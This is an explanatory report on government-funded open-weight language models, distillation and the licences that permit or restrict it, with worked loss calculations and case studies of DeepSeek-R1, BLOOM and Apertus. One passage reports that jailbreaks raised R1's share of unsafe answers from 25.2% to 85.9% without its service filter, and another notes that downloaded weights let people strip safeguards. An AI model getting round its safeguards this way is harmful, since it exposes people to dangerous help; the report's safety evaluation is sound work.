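# Publicly funded open-weight AI models with distillation rights, and the trade-offs with proprietary access

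## Open weights, distillation and the right to distil

Several governments now pay for artificial intelligence (AI) models that answer questions, write software and summarise documents. Each must decide who can have the model afterwards. It can let the developer keep the model and sell access to it, as most AI companies do, or have the developer publish it for anyone to download. It can also give everyone permission to use the published model as a teacher when training other models, a technique called *distillation*. A *distillation right* is that permission, whether it comes from a licence, a contract or a law.

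### Weights, and who holds them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that its code uses to compute those probabilities. Initial training on enormous amounts of text produces a *base model*, which continues a passage well but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* turns the base model into something that follows instructions, reasons at length or uses tools. Anyone who has the weights can then train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*.

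Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped guide. But the finished weights are files that cost almost nothing to copy.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, usually wrongly. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running it, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private where the developer has no right to share them, provided the description is complete.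 Meta's Llama models do not qualify, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because Meta releases code for running them but not for training them, and the licence restricts their use. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats openness as a matter of degree and argues that even partly open models can help outside firms learn and catch up. For distillation, the licence matters more than the missing training data, because a person can distil from the weights without seeing the data.

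Under *proprietary access*, the owner keeps the weights, and people use the model through the owner's service and on the owner's terms. They can use a chat application or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Some owners let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the owner still runs the tuned version.

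The owner of a proprietary model decides who may run it, and can monitor requests, cut off a customer, fix a fault for every user at once, and switch the model off. Publishing the weights ends nearly all of that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, including on confidential records, without the developer seeing any of it. They can also modify it, whether to adapt it to a minority language or medical notes or to remove its *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. A proprietary service can add further safeguards around the model, such as filters on requests, which a downloaded copy lacks. The developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone adopt it.

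Once a model's weights have been released, they are almost impossible to withdraw. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy still has the model. This also protects a hospital or ministry that has built a system on downloaded weights, because no supplier can take the model away from it.

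### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. Hinton and his colleagues at Google wanted an alternative to averaging the predictions of many large networks, which gave better results than any single network but was too slow and expensive for a service with many users. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a small model could learn what a large collection of models had learned, and Hinton and his colleagues developed the idea into a more general method. The large model is now called the *teacher* and the model being trained is called the *student*.

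To distil a language model, people write a small set of prompts, which a model can expand into a much larger one. The prompts go to the teacher, and a program collects the answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent projects also collect the teacher's written reasoning to improve the student's.

Training examples written by a model are called *synthetic data*, and their quality is uneven before filtering. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual filters. A program removes near-duplicates, discards incoherent text, checks the format and keeps the answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. Code and mathematics allow a stricter test, because a computer can run the program or check the result and discard whatever fails. Without filtering, the student model reproduces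 the teacher's mistakes and mannerisms along with its skills.

During training, the student processes each prompt together with the teacher's answer. At every token of the answer, the training program slightly adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more probable. Training aims to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. For this simple form of distillation, *SODA* (2026) defines the loss as the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's whole answer, given the prompt. The prompt's own tokens do not count towards the loss. Once trained, the student can provide data for another round.

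Distillation does not produce a copy of the teacher. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which students matched a teacher's style but were less accurate on facts, and other work in which small students did badly on rarely mentioned facts. They also describe small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from the elaborate reasoning of a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. If that holds widely, a public model some way behind the frontier could still be a good teacher for small models, although it could hardly pass on abilities it lacks.

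### Written answers and full probabilities

A written answer shows only a small part of what the teacher computes. Suppose a teacher with a vocabulary of just three tokens has reached the words "take the tablets with". It gives "food" a probability of 0.7, "water" 0.2 and "milk" 0.1, while the student so far gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A customer of a service sees one word, probably "food", but someone who holds the teacher's weights can see all three of its probabilities, because the model computes them before choosing a word.

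With the numbers in hand, a developer can train the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, set out in its standard form. For one position in a text it is a sum over all the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} p_{\text{teacher}} \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}\right)$$

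For the tablets:

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085$$

Individual terms can be negative, as two are here, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Training reduces the divergence. Each token has a raw score, which the model converts into a probability, and Hinton and colleagues derive how the loss changes with each score. In the simplest case, this slope is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives −0.2 for "food" and +0.1 each for "water" and "milk". Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score of "food" and lowers the other two. One step of size one on the scores would change the student's probabilities to about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and reduce the divergence from 0.085 to about 0.036. Real training adjusts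 the weights that produce the scores, for many positions at once, so the average divergence falls gradually and seldom reaches zero.

If only the teacher's written answers are available, the target at this position is 1 for the word the teacher happened to write and 0 for every other word. If that word was "food", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the training program pushes the student towards giving "food" a probability of 1. Over many repetitions, the teacher would also write "water" two times in ten and "milk" one time in ten, and the average push would be in the same direction as before. But a customer pays for each draw and rarely gets many from the same point in the same text.

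Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities hold much of what a teacher has learned. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than "carrot" gets, and those ratios reveal how the classifier generalises. To make these differences influence training, Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's scores by a *temperature* above one before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of two, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

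In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. In a second experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against answering "3", though they tuned that correction on the test images. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

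Customers of the leading services usually get no token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates what the main companies' APIs returned for models released up to March 2026. Anthropic had never provided token probabilities for its Claude models. Google provided them for the twenty most likely tokens with Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI provided them for up to twenty tokens with GPT-4.1, none with GPT-5, and up to five with GPT-5.4, but only in some configurations of that model.

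Access to the weights makes further methods possible. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that a student trained only on the teacher's sentences has no practice in continuing from its own flawed ones, so its errors compound over a long task. A developer can also train the student to match values from inside the teacher's layers. Swift and Psounis tried this with a teacher of 2.8 billion weights and a student of 1.4 billion. Ordinary probability matching did not improve the student's average score on nine benchmarks, which was 0.4236 before distillation and 0.4232 after. Their full method, which adds the internal values and a modified target, raised the score to 0.4358.

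That is a modest improvement from a short training run, with a teacher only twice the student's size, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. The probability-matching methods that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) surveys also need a teacher and student with the same vocabulary, so a developer whose student divides text into different tokens may have to train on the teacher's written answers instead. Written answers can be good enough. Swift and Psounis call text-only methods very effective and point to Vicuna and Alpaca, two early assistants that researchers trained this way. Holding the weights therefore makes distillation richer and probably cheaper per example, but developers can distil a model without them.

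### Public money, published weights and permission

The policy combines three choices that a government could make separately: putting public money or publicly owned computing time into a model, ensuring that its weights are published, and ensuring that everyone has permission to distil it. The usual tool is a *funding condition*, an obligation attached to the money, such as a duty to publish.

The licence on a model's weights determines whether people may legally distil from it, even if anyone can download them. Someone who has downloaded a model can distil from it in private without the developer seeing, but the licence can still restrict this. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the licence of a model that generates training data as carefully as the licence of any human-written data. Most commercial services forbid customers to train competing models on their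 outputs, whereas the licence of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, expressly allows distillation.

Existing arrangements show the elements coming apart.

| Arrangement | Public money | Weights anyone may download | Permission to distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | Yes, €13.5 million | No, on request and for a fee | Depends on the terms of access |
| Llama, Meta | No | Yes | Depends on the licence |
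| Gemini, as supplied to Apple | No | No | Yes, for Apple, by private contract |

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model to which the government contributed €13.5 million, according to TNO, the research organisation that presents the project. Despite this funding, the weights are not openly published. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that there is a fee for them because the subsidy conditions require the project to recover its running costs. The developers do plan to publish the training dataset, which open-weight projects usually withhold.

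Meta funded Llama with a very large investment of its own. Foster describes the model's licence as relatively permissive, allowing firms, within some limits, to download it, adapt it and use it commercially without a fee. Those limits also determine whether a given firm may distil from Llama, so publication alone does not imply permission.

Apple has an unusual arrangement with Google. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can produce smaller models from it. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* explains that Apple trains the smaller model on answers and reasoning that Gemini generates. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) quotes the original report as adding that a smaller model trained with this much access can imitate Gemini's internal computations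 as well as its answers. Apple's contract gives it much of what a public open-weight programme would offer everyone, but others benefit only through Apple's products.

A programme that made all three choices would affect competition among AI developers, the misuse of AI, and safety evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. When assessing misuse, analysts commonly consider *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that even if each release in a series adds an acceptably small risk, the total increase can be large.

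## DeepSeek-R1: a licence that permits distillation

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, 79.8% of R1's answers were right, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, one of the best proprietary models of the time. DeepSeek released R1 without public money and gave everyone permission to distil from it.

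### Permission to use the weights and the answers

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work if they keep its copyright notice. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described the terms as "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also changed the rules for API customers, writing that "API outputs can now be used for fine-tuning & distillation". A developer could therefore train a model on answers from their own copy of R1 or on answers bought from DeepSeek's service.

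The announcement matters because the MIT licence does not mention distillation. Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, which presents a licence designed for AI models, explains that MIT and similar software licences do not explicitly account for weights or outputs. Permission to use software without restriction probably covers distillation, but a cautious company would want explicit permission. DeepSeek removed the doubt with a few words, and a government could include the same words in a funding condition at no cost.

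### How R1 learned to reason

R1's base model has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it mainly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Their first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. It earned a reward for a correct mathematical result or for code that passed its tests, and another for laying out the answer properly. The program then computed an *advantage* for each answer, where r is that answer's reward:

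$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and layout does not count. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. A weak model will often get all 16 answers wrong, in which case the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing useful from the question.

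R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, Guo and colleagues added a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, a round of fine-tuning on selected answers, and a final stage that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour.

### The distillation experiment

Guo and colleagues then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples for training smaller models. About 600,000 contained reasoning and 200,000 covered other work such as writing and role-play, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models on these examples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. These models were trained only on R1's text, without its token probabilities, and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

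The results in the table are percentages, except for Codeforces, a programming contest site with a rating system similar to that of chess. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
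| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
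| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not given |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading proprietary models of 2024, on both mathematics tests, but did much worse than either on LiveCodeBench and on GPQA's science questions. Its GPQA score of 33.8% is not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Evidently a very small model could learn R1's way of working through a mathematics problem but could hold little of its knowledge of science. The mathematics comparison also favours the students, because neither proprietary model reasoned at length. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens.

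The 32B model distilled from R1 scored within about seven points of it on AIME with a twentieth of the weights. It needs far less memory than R1 but not much less computation, because it uses all 32 billion weights for each token and R1 uses 37 billion. The distilled models with 14 billion weights or fewer need much less of both.

To test whether a teacher was necessary, Guo and colleagues trained a 32B Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The distilled model also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, 7 on GPQA and under 3 on MATH-500, where both models were close to the maximum. Reinforcement learning was even less reliable with smaller models. In early trials, 7B and 16B models did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves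 as their answers grew longer. A later 7B mathematics model did improve with reinforcement learning and reached 22.3%. The distilled 7B model scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer version of Qwen.

A strong teacher can show a small model correct solutions that it would rarely find by itself. DeepSeek had already paid the high cost of finding them when it trained R1, so the students' training costs do not include it. The economic argument for a public teacher model is that the government pays for this search once, and every university or company with a modest budget can train on the results. From the same experiment, Guo and colleagues also concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A distillation right helps others catch up with the teacher, but someone must still pay to train the next one.

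### What the scores leave out

Because the student models learned from text alone, the experiment does not measure the value of the published weights. Buying 600,000 reasoning examples through DeepSeek's service, with the same average length as R1's answers to those competition problems, would have cost about $12,000 at the launch price, or several times that if the customer discarded many wrong answers. At that price, permission to distil and readable reasoning mattered more than having the weights, at least for this simple form of distillation.

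Guo and colleagues also compared distillation with reinforcement learning as alternatives, although a developer can use one after the other. They expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially but left that work to others.

The tests cover mathematics, science and programming, not safeguards. R1's own safeguards were weak without the filter that DeepSeek runs around its service. When Guo and colleagues combined questions from a safety test with *jailbreaks*, instructions written to get past a model's safeguards, the share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the filter, which downloaded copies lack, the share with jailbreaks was 4.3%. The students did not go through R1's final stage of training for harmlessness, so they could learn safe behaviour only by imitating the examples. A public programme that publishes a teacher would need to test typical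 students too.

R1's base model may itself have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues report that they did not deliberately include synthetic data in its training, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on recent web text faces the same possibility, which makes it hard to establish that a model learned nothing from a particular earlier model.

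### How other licences treat distillation

A distilled model is subject to both its teacher's licence and the licence of the model it was fine-tuned from. DeepSeek could give away its own rights in R1, but two of the models it distilled from R1 began as Llama models, so Meta's licence still applies to those.

Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023 prohibited distillation into rival models by barring people from using Llama 2's outputs to improve any other large language model. According to IntuitionLabs's guide to open-weight licences, Meta narrowed the ban in Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, while Tencent, a Chinese technology company, keeps a similar ban for its Hunyuan models. Since Llama 3.1, developers may train other models on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes the result must begin its name with "Llama". This requirement is easy to miss or ignore. DeepSeek named its two Llama-based student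 models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, with "Llama" near the end instead of at the start.

Google's original 2024 terms for its Gemma models allowed distillation but applied restrictions to the student model. They treated a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma as a derivative of Gemma, so anyone distributing it had to impose Google's list of prohibited uses on the next user. Google dropped those terms in 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence like MIT with an added grant of patent rights. Apache 2.0 does not mention a model's outputs and places no restriction on training with them.

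While Meta and Google were loosening their terms, several Chinese companies tightened theirs, mostly to control who sells access to a model. Huxiu's August licence comparison, *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), reports that people may still download, modify, fine-tune and commercially use Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. But a company that runs models as a service for others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Alibaba set a similar condition for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro.

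Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro also has its own licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* model card lists simply as "kimi-k3.1-pro". Developers can't infer the terms from that name as they could from "MIT" or "Apache 2.0", so anyone planning to distil from the model has to read the licence itself. The restrictions can also depend on who provides the model. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models on its platform, forbids its customers to use them or their outputs to train or distil a competing model. It describes the Kimi models as proprietary, although Moonshot publishes weights for models in the same family.

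Amazon released Ergo, a programming model with 1.1 trillion weights, on December 1, 2026, under the most recent of these licences, and emphasised the control that open weights give customers (Amazon, 2026). KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the licence, lists broad permission to use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. Companies that host it for others need a separate contract if their revenue exceeds $20 million, the same threshold that Moonshot set for K3. The licence forbids trying to reconstruct Ergo's training data, but KIberblick found no rule on whether its outputs may train other models. Developers who distil from Ergo can cite their general permission to use it, but they have no assurance like DeepSeek's.

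Within one or two model generations, some of these licences became more permissive and others more restrictive. A public programme that relies on private companies for its teacher models could face different terms with the next version. If the government funds the model itself, it can guarantee permission to distil before training begins.

### Inkling: an American model with a Chinese teacher

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It trained the base model from scratch and, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, post-training began with fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight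 teacher models, and most of the remaining computation went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Thinking Machines thus combined distillation and reinforcement learning, which Guo and colleagues had compared as alternatives.

Inkling is about as large as its teacher, Kimi K2.5, with 975 billion weights according to Willison's *Inkling* (2026). Distillation gave it a starting point from which it could learn by trial and error. So much training followed that it is unclear how much of Inkling's final ability came from Kimi. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* is little help, because its section on synthetic data is a single sentence that doesn't mention a teacher.

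Moonshot released K2.5 under a "Modified MIT License", according to a guide to the Kimi K2.5 API. The version for the earlier Kimi K2 adds one condition, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, to the standard MIT text. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list whether the condition would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on it. The wording does not settle this, or whether a distilled student model counts as a derivative work.

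This uncertainty matters in practice for Inkling, which Thinking Machines released under Apache 2.0. Companies that build on Inkling are not told to display Kimi's name, and many will not know that Kimi was one of its teacher models. If a teacher's licence does impose duties on student models, developers who build on those students can be unaware of them. A licence that permits distillation without conditions avoids this problem.

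The best of DeepSeek's 2025 students had 70 billion weights or fewer, but developers now call much larger models "small". Willison gives the planned size of Inkling-Small as 276 billion weights, of which it would use 12 billion for each token, so it would need little computation for its size but a lot of storage. In Amazon's December 2026 comparison, its successor, Inkling 2 Small, completed 67.3% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 60.1% for the previous generation's proprietary Claude Opus 4.8 and 71.3% for the current Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. Smaller open-weight models can now come close to the frontier in some kinds of programming but remain far behind in other work.

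## BLOOM and Apertus: two European models trained on public computers

In July 2022, before DeepSeek wrote distillation into its own terms, a research project with French public support released BLOOM under a licence that expressly covers distillation and sets conditions on it. The Swiss model Apertus followed in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, which imposes very few conditions. Both teams trained on national supercomputers and let anyone download the weights, so the main difference for a distiller is the licence.

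### BLOOM's licence and the models distilled from it

BLOOM came out of BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers that Hugging Face coordinated. The French research agencies CNRS and GENCI granted the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, while Hugging Face and other employers contributed staff. Training took almost four months on 384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The model has 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

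BigScience (2022) started from Apache 2.0, added a list of forbidden uses, and called the result a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The restrictions apply to BLOOM and to its "derivatives", an unusually broad category that includes any model created by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" of BLOOM so that the new model performs similarly. The definition explicitly covers distillation that uses BLOOM's internal values and training on synthetic data that BLOOM generated. A student trained only on BLOOM's written answers is therefore a derivative if its developer was trying to imitate BLOOM, though a model that picked up some BLOOM text from the web by accident probably is not.

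If a university distils BLOOM into a small model and gives it to a software company, the university must include BLOOM's use restrictions in their agreement as enforceable terms and provide a copy of the licence. If the company then builds a chatbot for a clinic, it must bind the clinic to the same restrictions, even if the clinic only reaches the chatbot through an API, because the licence treats a hosted service as distribution. One of the 13 restrictions forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so the clinic could not use the chatbot to explain a blood test. Others forbid publishing machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, or making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights.

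BLOOM's restrictions also apply to the student model, but the university can otherwise choose its own terms. It can sell the model, or keep the weights secret and charge for access. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide from Responsible AI Licenses, describes the same arrangement in the successor licence that BigScience wrote for other kinds of model, which allows free reuse as long as the restrictions on behaviour always apply, including to derivative works. Because of its licence's restrictions, BLOOM does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

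### How Switzerland built Apertus

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) provided more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer for Apertus and related research models, according to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*. The ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, also funded the work, and the telecommunications company Swisscom was the main outside partner.

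*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly forty times as much text as BLOOM had. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, and the collection covered 1,811 languages. The main run of the 70B model used around 6 million GPU hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that run would cost around $12 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed attempts. This is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars companies spend on leading models.

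Hernández-Cano and colleagues also excluded web pages that sites had asked automated collectors to avoid, using a file called robots.txt. They applied the requests in force in January 2025 even to pages that others had collected years before. They filtered out personal data and toxic text, and used a training method that made the model much less likely to repeat documents word for word. For post-training they rejected every dataset whose licence was unclear, barred commercial use or required users to share their results on the same terms.

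That last rule sharply lowered one test score in a trial with the 8B model. They fine-tuned one copy on a popular set of examples and another on the same set after removing the material with unsuitable licences. On a strictly marked version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the first copy scored 51.3% and the second 25.3%. Most of the second copy's other scores were within a few points of the first's, and some were higher.

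The finished 70B assistant was good at languages and weak at mathematics and programming. The table compares it with OLMo 2, an American model whose developers also published their training data, and with two open-weight models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba. All figures are percentages reported by Hernández-Cano and colleagues. Global-MMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, multilingual HellaSwag tests common sense, MATH consists of competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming, allowing ten attempts at each task.

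| Model | MMLU | Global-MMLU | Multilingual HellaSwag | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 44.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 77.8 | 53.8 | 60.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 77.7 | 51.5 | 67.8 | 95.4 |

When Apertus appeared, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were about a year old, and neither was at the frontier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute part of Apertus's gap in mathematics and programming to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most of the rival models had gone through. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at launch.

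Apertus 1.5 came out on July 24, 2026. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* model card, the team trained the existing 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70B on another 2 trillion. The new version accepts images and sound, and can reason at length before it answers. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS's announcement (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models. Measured against the whole policy, Apertus has public funding and published weights but deliberately does not aim for frontier capability.

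### What a distiller may do with Apertus

Apache 2.0 places no conditions on student models, so someone who distils from Apertus can release the student under any licence, or not at all, and needn't impose rules on its users. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the foundations of MeditronFO, a framework for building medical language models. If they had started from BLOOM, its licence would have prohibited using the models to give medical advice, and the same restriction would have applied to any smaller model they distilled.

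Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, but users who download version 1.5 from Hugging Face must also accept an acceptable use policy and share an email address. Contributors to a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum noticed that the policy for version 1.0 obliged users to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against legal claims arising from their use of the model. One contributor argued that a person who gets an unmodified copy from somebody else under Apache 2.0 never accepts the policy and so is not bound by it. If that is correct, the policy mainly burdens people who download from the official page. A government that wants to grant a clear distillation right would do better to leave out such a policy.

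The project has already used Apertus as a teacher itself. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, distilled the 8B model into students of about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights. They ran 1.7 trillion tokens of text through the teacher once and stored its 256 highest probabilities for every position, which filled about 1.5 petabytes of disk. Each student then learned from a mixture of the two signals available to a distiller who holds the weights:

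$$\text{loss} = 0.9 \times D_{KL} + 0.1 \times (-\ln q)$$

Here D is the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and q is the probability the student assigns to the actual next word in the text. No customer of a leading proprietary service could use this method.

Storing the teacher's probabilities took 1.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training the three students took another 3.0 × 10²². The total is about 12% of the computing used to train the 8B teacher. On six tests of general language understanding, the largest student averaged 61.5%, against 65.0% for the teacher. The smallest scored 51.8%, close to the 52.2% of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Even if all the computing for the stored probabilities is counted towards the smallest student, it needed only a quarter of the computing used for Qwen3-0.6B. The two models also differ in their training data, so distillation may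 not be the only reason it needed less. The students shared their teacher's weakness in mathematics and in following instructions.

### Can a licence bind a distilled model?

BLOOM's conditions only matter if a court would enforce them against the developer of a student model, which is doubtful for several reasons. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. But copyright protects human expression, and training software computes a model's weights automatically. There may therefore be no copyright in the weights, although the model's developer could argue that the choice of data and settings was creative enough to qualify.

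Even if copyright protects the teacher's weights, a student model contains none of them. Its weights are new numbers, often in a different arrangement, and its developer may have used only the teacher's answers, which may have no human author either. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, another discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one contributor adds that exceptions to copyright might permit the training. The United States has fair use, and the European Union and Japan have exceptions for text and data mining. AI companies rely on the same rules when they train on other people's writing, so it would be awkward for them to argue that distillers can't.

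The same contributor thinks that contract law gives the licensor a better argument. A person who downloads a model and accepts its terms may have promised to treat any distilled model in a certain way, and can be held to that promise whether or not copyright applies. But a contract binds only the people who made it. If a researcher accepts BLOOM's licence, generates a million answers and posts them online, a company that trains a model on them without ever seeing the licence has agreed to nothing. BigScience tried to limit this with a clause that no use of the output may break the licence, but that clause also binds only people who accepted it. The licence also does not clearly require the researcher to attach its restrictions to the answers, because the duty to pass them on covers BLOOM and its derivatives, and a set of answers is arguably neither.

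A licensor would also have to prove that the student model was trained on its model's outputs. Two models can give similar answers because they learned from the same web pages, including pages of AI-written text like those in R1's training data. Ordinary data cleaning also removes some of the evidence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, for example, deleted names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from their post-training examples so that Apertus would not misidentify itself. They published their methods, but another developer could delete the same names to hide which model it had distilled.

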